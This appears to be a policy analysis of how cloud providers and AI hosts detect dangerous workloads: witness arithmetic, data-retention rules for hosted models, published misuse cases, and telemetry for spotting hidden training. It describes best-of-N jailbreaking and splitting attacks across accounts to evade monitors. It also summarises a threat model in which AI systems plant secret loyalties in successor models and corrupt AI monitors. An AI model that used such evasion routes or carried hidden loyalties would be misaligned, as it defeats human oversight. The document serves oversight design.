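These estimates apply to outside customers. When Google trains Gemini, the Google employees developing the model write the code and choose the data, so they see everything. But the engineers who run Google's data centres may know little more about the work than Oracle's engineers know about OpenAI's.

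The customer's own staff have the fullest view of what runs on a rented cluster, but even they can lose it. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how customers can lock their own administrators out of a machine that handles sensitive data. At a company that did this, the administrator who maintains the servers would be no better placed than an Amazon technician to notice a dangerous training run.

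## Whether fewer observers means less is noticed

The argument from lost witnesses depends on the inference that a danger in a workload is less likely to come to light if fewer people can see the workload. Simple probability supports this only if the observers act independently, and people who work in the same data centres often don't.

### The arithmetic of many observers

Suppose N people can observe a dangerous workload, and each has the same chance, p, over a year of noticing the danger and getting a report to someone who can act. Each person fails with probability 1 − p. If the observers are independent, meaning that one person's silence doesn't make anyone else's more likely, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one report is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

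As an illustration, p could be 0.5%. An observer might have a 10% chance of coming across a trace in a given year, a 25% chance of recognising it, a 40% chance of being free and willing to report it, and a 50% chance of reaching the right person. Multiplying the chances for these four steps of noticing gives 0.5%.

With 1,000 such observers, each with a 0.5% chance of making a report within a year, the chance of at least one report is about 99%. With 100 it is 39%, and with 10 it is 5%. The first losses matter little, since going from 1,000 observers to 500 only lowers the chance to 92%, but going from 500 to 100 lowers it by another 53 percentage points. Greater skill can make up for smaller numbers. Ten observers who each have a 5% chance do about as well as 100 who each have 0.5%.

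### Observers who fail together

A thousand engineers at one provider work under the same confidentiality terms, look at the same dashboards and answer to the same legal department. If one shared cause keeps all of them from reporting in half of cases, the chance of a report falls from 99% to about 50%, and hiring more engineers cannot raise it above half.

Dividing the same 1,000 people among ten companies would make a report much more likely, but only if all ten companies could see the same workload. In that case, if each company silenced its own staff half the time, independently of the others, the chance of a report would be about 89%. Usually, though, a single provider runs a workload. If Amazon's cloud were broken into ten firms, a customer's cluster would still be visible to only one of them, with perhaps a tenth of the staff.

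The number of companies in the market therefore matters less than the number of separate organisations that hold traces of the same workload. At least two hold them at Abilene, but perhaps only one does when Google trains Gemini. The concern about losing observers is thus stronger for companies that train on their own machines than for large clouds in general.

One strong monitor with a 60% chance of catching the activity in a year, perhaps an automated system backed by a team of investigators, is more likely to catch it than 100 of these weak witnesses but less likely than 1,000 independent ones. About 183 independent witnesses would match it. The monitor is also more likely to catch the activity than 1,000 witnesses if a shared cause silences them all half the time.

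The comparison changes if the activity goes on for several years:

| Observers | Chance of a report within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent witnesses | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 independent witnesses | 39% | 92% |
| 10 independent witnesses | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 witnesses, with a lasting 50% chance that all are silenced | 50% | 50% |
| One monitor with a fresh 60% chance each year | 60% | 99% |
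| One monitor that can recognise only 60% of dangerous activities | 60% | 60% |

A monitor that runs much the same software every year is probably closer to the last row than to the one above it. If it cannot recognise an activity in the first year, it may well still miss that activity in the fifth. A hundred people with different jobs and backgrounds are more likely to notice it eventually.

### How often people reveal secrets

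Evidence about the true value of p is poor. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate something like it. It used three secrets that came out in the United States to estimate how long a large group could keep one. These were PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme exposed by the contractor Edward Snowden; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence.

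| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of a leak, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Grimes treated leaks as rare random events. In his model, the chance that a secret has come out after t years is 1 − e^(−φt). The yearly rate of exposure, φ, is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of people who know the secret and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. To estimate p, he assumed that each exposed secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Using his lowest estimate of p, he calculated that a group can have at most about 2,500 members if it wants to keep the risk of exposure under 5% for five years, and about 1,250 for ten years.

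These rates are far below 0.5%. At Grimes's lowest estimate, 1,000 observers would have only a 0.4% chance of producing a report in a year, and at his highest, about 22%. However, he deliberately chose large headcounts so that his estimates would favor the secret-keepers. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 25 people had known, the same calculation would give a p of about 0.5%, more than a thousand times Grimes's figure.

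The headcounts are mostly guesswork, so we can learn little from the three cases about individuals, but more about how long whole institutions kept a secret. On Grimes's assumptions, the yearly rate of exposure was about 12% for PRISM and the FBI, and about 3% for Tuskegee, regardless of how many people knew.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had applied a formula for constant risk to groups that shrink as their members die. His curves for the total chance of exposure rose and then fell, although a cumulative chance cannot fall. In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk over time. The error did not affect his results for groups of constant size. His main conclusions rest on those groups,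 which are also the closer match for a provider's staff.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could sample only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did. This would make Grimes's estimates of p too high. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset it. There is no good way to settle this with three cases whose estimates differ by a factor of 60.

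Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006, several years before Snowden, the AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information without much effect. Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. Klein is probably the closest of these people to a data-centre technician. He had access, recognised what he saw and spoke publicly, but his disclosure still didn't lead to much change.

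The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so a great many people could have learned of the study. A group of Black professionals, including an employee of the health service responsible, sent an editorial denouncing it to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, but this had no effect. The study continued for about 25 years after penicillin had become an effective treatment. More readers would probably have made little difference while those who could stop the study did not consider it a scandal.

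Hagen also borrows a criticism from the philosopher Dentith, that the people who exposed these secrets had not been conspirators themselves. This weakens Grimes's model of conspiracies but makes his cases more relevant to cloud providers, because a technician who notices a dangerous workload would also be an insider who came across something she had never agreed to hide.

Grimes's work weakly supports the idea that secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. We can't infer from it whether a provider with 1,000 engineers is likely to have one who speaks out.

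### Why a few strong observers might do better

In the simple model, every observer sees enough to recognise the danger, but a customer who wants to hide can make sure that none of them does. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) compares this with banking, where some customers began to split their transactions across accounts and days when US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. An AI developer could likewise divide a large project into smaller ones that each fall below a reporting threshold.

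If a developer spreads 20 accounts over 20 providers, each provider may see too little to recognise the danger. A provider that hosts all 20 can have its fraud team look for shared payment details or internet addresses and add up the usage. Egan and Heim think providers probably already do something similar to stop customers from evading their terms of service. Departments within one company can share records without the legal barrier that separate providers may face, since Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

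Large providers also get more practice. If one customer in 100,000 is dangerous, a provider with a million customers will have about ten and can use the first few to learn how to spot the rest. A provider with 1,000 customers will probably have none. It is also unlikely to employ a virologist or a team of cybercrime investigators, while a hyperscaler can spread their salaries over a huge business. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that several AI companies can benefit from one provider's investment in security.

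More observers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of 1,000 observers has a 0.1% chance per year of wrongly reporting a given harmless workload. About 63% of harmless workloads would then be reported at least once a year, and whoever received the reports would struggle to find the few that mattered. A central team can compare reports and check them against billing and network records before raising the alarm.

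Finally, a regulator can supervise a few large companies more closely than thousands of small ones. Heim and colleagues describe compute providers as a possible "first line of detection" for violations of AI rules. They note that far fewer companies can host the most advanced AI than can run a bank, and that each typically serves several AI developers. Compute providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material, so a duty to report certain AI workloads would not be entirely new. Such a duty could also override a confidentiality clause that would otherwise stop a provider from reporting.

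Banking history suggests that such a duty needs enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. With only a few providers, a regulator could more easily check whether each was reporting, and one fine might get the whole industry's attention.

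These points make a strong case for concentration when the suspect is a customer, but a much weaker one when the suspect is the provider. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover companies that use their own computing power, so that nobody can avoid them by calling the work internal. But the monitoring team would be reporting on its own employer. If managers suppressed nine out of ten such reports, the monitor's 60% chance would fall to 6%, about the same as for ten weak witnesses.

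### When AI systems replace the staff

The number of human witnesses could fall even if the number of companies stayed the same. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and argues in part that leaders have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, officials can resign and employees can expose their company. If AI systems do the work instead, leaders no longer need these people's cooperation.

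An executive who wants to train a model with a hidden purpose currently needs engineers to write the code, prepare the data and run the training. Some of them will learn what the model is for as they work. They are much more likely to notice a problem than a technician who sees only a busy machine, so they may matter as much for detection as hundreds of more distant observers. Davidson and colleagues argue that once AI systems can do all this work, a small group could develop increasingly advanced models without involving anyone else.

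By the earlier arithmetic, if a developer's informed staff shrank from 1,000 to 10, the chance of a report would fall from 99% to 5%. Buying computing power from more cloud companies would do little to replace those people, because a provider's staff usually cannot see the developer's code or data.

AI systems could in principle monitor for dangerous activity themselves. They can read every log and don't get tired, so an AI monitor might recognise far more than the engineers it replaced. But copies of one model are much less independent than separate people, because they share the same training. If one copy fails to recognise a danger, the others will often fail too. Davidson and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which an executive has AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which then pass it on to their successors. The entire AI workforce could then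 derive from one compromised system, and any monitor built on that system could fail just when it was needed.

Davidson and colleagues were writing about systems much more capable than those of April 2025, and they expect automation to be gradual. They also suggest ways to keep independent witnesses. Companies could log how their own staff use AI, give outside auditors access to training data and code, and set up AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. Several developers with similarly capable models could monitor one another's systems. These measures could work, but most of them need the company's leaders to set them up and leave them in place, or a government to force them to, whereas an engineer with a conscience can speak out without any prior arrangement.

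In the same work, Davidson and colleagues recommend against centralising AI development in one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. They acknowledge that a single project could improve security and reduce the pressure to race. But it would also create a single point of failure, and outsiders might lack the expertise to check its models for secret loyalties.

### Which conditions favour which side

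Whether many witnesses or a strong monitor does better depends on four conditions, and the earlier figures give a rough idea of how much each matters.

- **Independence.** A thousand witnesses with a 0.5% chance each do better than the 60% monitor as long as a shared cause silences them in fewer than about 40% of cases. A confidentiality clause that covers every employee could easily exceed that.
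- **Skill.** If p falls below about 0.09%, even 1,000 independent witnesses do worse than the monitor. All three of Grimes's estimates are below this level, although his headcounts push them down. Witnesses who see only power readings and bills are probably below it too.
- **Freedom to report.** The monitor's advantage depends on its owner wanting the danger to come out, or on a law that the owner cannot safely ignore.
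- **Coverage.** If each of the five hyperscalers, with their 71% of the world's AI computing power, had a monitor with a 60% chance of success, and dangerous activity were spread evenly over all AI hardware, the overall chance of detection would be about 43%. In practice it could be much lower, because people with something to hide can choose a provider that does not look.

A provider can also have both monitoring and witnesses. A monitor with a 60% chance of producing a report and 100 independent witnesses would together have about a 76% chance, if the monitor and the witnesses did not fail for the same reasons. Better monitoring at a large provider is therefore no reason to weaken its employees' ability to speak out.

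These conditions probably favour concentration when a customer misuses a large cloud. Unless the customer is one of its biggest, the provider has more to gain from finding the culprit than from hiding the problem, and it can combine evidence that would otherwise be split among small firms. When the provider or its own AI laboratory is the suspect, a few people who know what is happening and can safely tell an outsider are probably more useful than any monitoring system the company could build.

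## Detecting misuse of AI models served through the cloud

A few strong observers have the best chance of noticing dangerous AI activity when a customer misuses a hosted model, because the host's software has to process every request. Whether a person can also read those requests depends on where the customer bought the model, and the rules on this changed several times in 2026.

### Who can read a prompt

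Suppose the insurer with the claims assistant replaces GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable 5.2 is a "Covered Model", Anthropic's label for models that could do unusual harm if misused. By default, somebody has to keep every prompt and answer for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that this rule follows the model onto every platform, but the company that keeps the text varies. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists six ways to buy Claude:

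| Where the insurer buys Claude | Who keeps the text | Whose staff may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google sets the rules |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic |

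Google offers the same Claude model under two sets of rules. In the version Google manages, Google is the data processor, meaning it handles the text on the customer's behalf, and the text stays in Google's cloud. In the other version, Anthropic handles the text as it would for a direct customer. Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its hosted-model service, but Anthropic is the data processor there. A Microsoft customer that normally has zero data retention must open a separate subscription to use a Covered Model. These rules are specific to Claude and may not apply to Google's Gemini models or to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

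Anthropic's employees cannot normally read the text it keeps. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an exception for conversations that automated systems have flagged as potentially harmful. A small group of approved reviewers can open these, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes most text after 30 days but may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

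### Amazon Bedrock's rules

On Bedrock, the customer chooses how much retention and review to allow, and each model has a minimum requirement. If the customer allows less than the model requires, Bedrock refuses the request. AWS's *Data retention* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* together set out four different treatments:

- **Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.** AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them.
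- **Older Claude models.** AWS's rules for these did not change. It keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, for example, even if the customer's settings would allow it to.
- **OpenAI's proprietary models, such as GPT-6 Astra.** AWS keeps only flagged traffic, again for up to 30 days.
- **OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.** These are exempt from the retention rule for OpenAI's other models.

AWS is not entirely consistent about what its reviewers may read. Its abuse-detection rules mention human review only for flagged traffic to Fable models, but its retention rules allow review of any request to them. According to both documents, AWS does not share retained content with the model's developer.

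Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to Fable on Bedrock, but AWS does the review, and Anthropic never sees what the reviewers read. AWS's reviewers may be less familiar than Anthropic with how people misuse Claude, but they don't work for the customer, so they could recognise and act on misuse that the customer would prefer to hide.

If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation. It can suspend a customer that doesn't reply or doesn't comply with the terms. Its abuse-detection rules mention reporting to the authorities only for apparent child sexual abuse imagery.

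### The dispute over retention

Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule on 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version available only to approved partners. Until then, many business customers had zero data retention. Automated classifiers checked each of their requests separately, and the system then discarded the text.

Anthropic argued that this was no longer enough, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. The whole set is plainly an attack, but any single version may look like an odd question from a confused user. State espionage and data extortion can also consist of tasks that each look like ordinary programming.

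Bedrock's original rule went further than the present one. AWS's launch announcement, as quoted by TomAnthony on Hacker News in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, warned customers that their data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary". The June version of AWS's *Data retention* described a setting, required for certain models, that let Bedrock pass content to developers. Three days after the launch, according to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic cited a US export-control directive and asked AWS to withdraw the two newly launched models from all users. By November, AWS was offering Fable 5 again, with its own staff doing the reviewing.

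Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected to the retention rule itself. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that privacy rules had kept such firms from adopting the new models. Customers told Anthropic that if another company stored their data, they would have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Many also worked under rules about who could see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees.

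OpenAI responded to the same problem on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the text stays on machines that the customer controls, and automated systems examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text, for instance to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer held.

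Outsiders could not check how well Private Safety Processing worked when OpenAI previewed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI planned to publish a white paper and begin the rollout in September.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September alongside Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The Stack reported that customers still have to retain data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can keep it in their own cloud accounts.

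The new system was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. AWS lists the same concession until 31 December 2026. Some large companies could therefore use these models for several months without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had called necessary. Anthropic may have considered these customers low-risk, but the exception suggests that large customers have considerable bargaining power over how closely they are monitored.

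### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, and Anthropic's own documents, the full version works as follows:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account. It controls the encryption keys and the list of people who can open the files, and it keeps a log of access.
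2. An employee or an AI agent sends Claude a request. Automated safeguards can still check that request by itself.
3. The system places the prompt and answer in the customer's storage. Anthropic and the cloud companies keep no copy once the transfer is complete.
4. Automated systems repeatedly analyse a rolling window of recent traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen passwords or access keys, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.
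5. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
6. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case from its storage or through an automated connection, opens the relevant conversations and decides what happened. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, adds that the team then reports back to Anthropic.

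On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves its environment. Microsoft Foundry did not yet support the system when the beta opened.

Customers can adopt the storage, the encryption keys and fully automated review separately. Those who choose fully automated review lose some services that require Anthropic to store their work, such as processing large batches of requests, and have to investigate the alerts themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated firm's security team now has to staff the alert queue.

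This will often be an improvement. If a thief steals an employee's access key and uses Claude to attack other companies, the employer probably wants to know and can cancel the key within minutes. Its security team also knows which employees are supposed to be testing the company's defences, whereas an outside reviewer would have to guess.

### When the security team is the problem

Suppose the head of security at a regional bank uses the bank's Claude account to build tools for breaking into a competitor's network. She spreads the work over three weeks and several staff accounts. Monitoring may well detect the pattern, but the Safety Case goes to her own team. She marks it as an authorised test of the bank's defences and tells Anthropic it was a false alarm.

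The automated system had access to the evidence and recognised the danger, but the alert reached the person with the most to lose from acting on it. The result could be quite different under the other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who outside the bank gets the alert? | Can they read the text? |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, approved reviewers can |
| 30-day retention, bought through Bedrock | AWS | Yes |
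| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI | No, they see only category and severity |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with fully automated review | Apparently nobody, unless the bank reports it | No |

If conversations are retained for 30 days, a reviewer who doesn't answer to her can read them and see the competitor's name. On Bedrock, she might intercept AWS's email if her team manages the account, but AWS could still suspend the bank's access.

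Private Safety Processing is less effective, though OpenAI would at least know that a serious cyber alert had occurred. Without the text, OpenAI could not tell an attack from a legitimate test, and she would probably be the one explaining the alert to OpenAI. Repeated alerts might still lead OpenAI to restrict the account or contact someone else at the bank.

The answer for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is less certain than the table suggests. Anthropic keeps its safety classifier results even for some customers with zero data retention, so that it can enforce its usage policy. It may also keep flagged content regardless of such arrangements, according to its API documentation. It is unclear whether either rule applies to a pattern found in customer-held data. If Anthropic at least records that each alert occurred, a long run of supposed false alarms from one bank could look suspicious.

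The bank could greatly reduce the problem by sending each Safety Case to a second department, such as internal audit, that does not report to the head of security. Large banks probably have people who could do this, but at a smaller company the same few people may run security, hold the encryption keys and answer Anthropic's questions.

A wholly criminal company would be worse still, since nobody there would want to report anything. However, only eligible organisations can use the system, and a new front company would probably struggle to qualify. A trusted employee of a respectable customer seems the more realistic threat.

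### Linking activity across customers

An attacker can also divide an operation among several customers' accounts. For example, a criminal group that has stolen access keys from five companies could use the first company's account to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, the second to write attack code, and the others to sort the files it steals. If Anthropic holds all five sets of conversations, its systems can in principle detect that they concern the same hospital, but this is much harder when each company holds its own conversations, encrypted under its own key.

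Anthropic and OpenAI both say their new systems can find patterns across accounts. But one customer may have thousands of accounts, and neither company has explained whether its system compares content from different customers. The design makes such comparisons difficult but not impossible, because automated systems still process the text. These systems could, for example, extract a coded description of each suspicious exchange and compare the descriptions centrally.

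OpenAI could make at least crude comparisons between customers. If ten customers had the same category of severe alert in one week, it could investigate whether a single group was responsible. Anthropic could try something similar with whatever classifier results it keeps. Shared payment details would do little to identify an attacker who had stolen access from genuine customers.

Cloud resale creates a similar gap. AWS can look across the Fable traffic it keeps for its own customers, and Google may be able to do the same in its cloud, but neither would ordinarily see the other's traffic. Anthropic doesn't see the text from either. Giving one company all of this traffic would close the gap, but that company would then hold an enormous store of other firms' secrets, which is largely what the banks objected to.

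### What monitoring has caught

The best evidence that provider monitoring works is the cases that companies have published. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes cases with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

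In one case, an attacker targeted about 50 organisations using an AI agent that assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. One agent's task might have seemed harmless on its own, which supports Anthropic's argument for looking across sessions. The radio station WDEZ quotes Anthropic's finding that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations, often with people only supervising.

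Anthropic disrupted what it calls "illicit distillation" by seven Chinese AI laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba.

Distillation is a useful test of monitoring because each question can be innocent. A laboratory that wanted ten million answers to train its own model could spread its questions over 10,000 accounts, with 1,000 questions each. An investigator who read one account would see what looked like a busy programmer or student. The evidence would be in patterns across accounts, such as shared question templates or a sudden rise in traffic, so a company that can compare many customers has a large advantage.

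But Anthropic loses business if a competitor copies Claude through distillation, so it has a strong commercial reason to investigate. It has less to gain from discovering that one of its most valuable customers is misusing the model. We therefore can't infer from its success against distillation how hard it would look for every other kind of misuse.

Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, about an earlier campaign against around 30 organisations, argues that only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their models. This is a fair description for Anthropic's direct customers but less so for Bedrock customers, because AWS does not pass retained conversations to Anthropic.

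### Stolen cloud accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), based on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes attackers who break into a company's cloud account and run AI models on it at the company's expense. Victims have received bills in the hundreds of thousands for this fraudulent use, and criminals trade access to models on underground markets.

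To the provider, such an attacker looks like an established customer with a real name and a good payment record. The provider's identity checks may make the stolen account more valuable, because the thief inherits the customer's reputation. A sudden change in usage is a better clue. A small firm that normally spends $500 a month on AI will probably notice a $200,000 bill, but perhaps not until weeks after the theft.

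A careful thief could avoid this by using a large company's account sparingly. An extra $500 a month would not stand out in the normal spending of a bank with 20,000 AI users. Detecting the thief would require noticing that the requests didn't fit the employee's job, and the bank is more likely than Anthropic or AWS to know what that job involves. Sending alerts to the customer therefore makes sense here, though it fails when the customer's security chief is responsible for the misuse.

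### Why the cases don't give a success rate

Anthropic's and Google's reports show that investigators can catch sophisticated misuse, but not what share of misuse they catch, because undetected cases aren't counted. A company that publishes 50 cases may have found 50 out of 60 or 50 out of 5,000. If the number doubles the next year, misuse may have doubled or the classifiers may have improved. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and may leave out the more embarrassing failures.

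One way to estimate the share of misuse that investigators catch would be to plant test cases. If a trusted outside team ran 100 realistic misuse campaigns without warning the investigators, and the investigators caught 60, this would suggest a detection rate of about 60% for campaigns of that kind. Real attackers might use methods the testers had not thought of, so the detection rate for real misuse could be lower.

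Another way to estimate how many cases go undetected would be to have two teams search the same traffic independently. Suppose the first finds 40 cases and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's cases, so it has probably found about half of all cases, which puts the total near 60. The teams have found 50 different cases between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same skilled attackers. The method also requires two organisations to have access to the same conversations, which the newer privacy arrangements make less likely.

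### Open-weight models on rented machines

This monitoring doesn't cover models that customers run themselves. If a criminal group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on eight rented GPUs, its prompts never pass through a hosted service, and the model's developer may not know the group exists. The compute provider's records look much the same whether the model is writing attack code or answering questions about parcel deliveries, and confidential computing can keep the provider from seeing more.

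Distillation makes this gap more serious. If a laboratory trains an open-weight model on Claude's answers, some of Claude's abilities become available to people Anthropic cannot monitor. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the laboratories Anthropic named, have published the weights of their leading models.

The people whose misuse Anthropic reported chose a service that Anthropic could monitor, perhaps because they wanted the strongest model or didn't expect to be caught. More cautious attackers may accept a somewhat weaker model in exchange for privacy. More of them will probably do so as monitoring of hosted models improves, so a developer could record fewer cases even if misuse hasn't fallen.

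## Detecting hidden training by a cloud customer

A customer who rents machines can use them to train a new model or run an existing one. The provider ordinarily can't read the customer's code or data, so it has to infer what the machines are doing from billing records and telemetry (routine measurements of how the hardware is working). Researchers call this workload classification. It matters most when a customer passes off a training run as other work, or doesn't report one that it has a duty to report.

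### Why training leaves traces

When a model answers a request, it processes the input in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which traces errors back to the model's weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the standard estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text, and training this way always requires the extra computation.

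Training is easier to recognize from how its power use varies over time than from its total power draw, which an inference service can roughly match by processing three times as much text. Training repeats a cycle of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update distinguishes training more than any other step.

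When a job runs on many linked chips, the chips have to exchange results before the next cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how a large training run alternates between high power while the chips calculate and lower power while they communicate, about once a second. In the paper's simulations, five minutes of readings from a power meter on a whole data centre were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Readings frequent enough to show this cycle make power more informative than *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggested, but any other work with a similar cycle also sets off the alarm.

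Network traffic is just as regular. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at Huawei's cloud business, uses a provider's network records to identify which chips are working together. The software puts chips that exchange data into the same group, then merges groups that occupy the same servers. From one minute of records covering 2,880 chips, it identified 19 separate training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the internal teams running them. It also worked out, with 100% accuracy, how the chips had divided the work in five jobs of 1,024 chips each.

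The system has run since October 2024 on a platform with hundreds of internal users and partner organisations. Its results show that a provider can learn a lot about a job from records that many providers already collect. But its purpose is to find faults in training jobs, so the results don't measure how well it would separate training from other work.

### How much computing a job could have done

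Multiplying the number of chips in the billing records by their top speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on a job's computation. Chips spend part of that time waiting for data or for one another, so a realistic estimate also multiplies by utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips achieve.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, is a good test case. Jiang and colleagues report that Meta trained it on 16,384 H100 GPUs for 54 days.

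1. Fifty-four days is about 4.67 million seconds, which gives 7.6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds.
2. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. The upper limit is therefore about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations.
3. If utilisation was 40%, the job did about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Either the chips averaged about 50% of their top speed or the run took longer than 54 days. A provider can tolerate an error of this size if it mainly wants to know which customers to ask about their work.

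Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four numbers. Heim and colleagues' estimate for a 10²⁶-operation run in effect assumed that chips would run at about a fifth of their top speed. A provider that used this assumption for Llama would have put the total at 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half of what Meta reported.

These estimates matter because some legal duties depend on how much computation was used in training. Rahman notes that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶. The Llama job would have passed the EU threshold at a utilisation of 13%, so a provider could be almost sure that it had. The upper limit of 7.6 × 10²⁵ rules out passing California's only if the job didn't use 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on an H100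 and would raise the limit to 1.5 × 10²⁶. To get a limit that no customer could exceed, the provider has to assume the chip's fastest arithmetic.

A developer can calculate the same total from the size of the model and the amount of training text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the forward pass takes about two operations per weight and the backward pass takes four. With 405 billion weights, that is about 2.4 trillion operations per token, so Meta's total corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The provider normally knows neither the model's size nor the amount of text, but if a customer had to declare both, the provider could compare them with the bill. It could then ask for an explanation from a customer that declared a small model but paid for ten times the computing it needed.

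### A test with nine measurements

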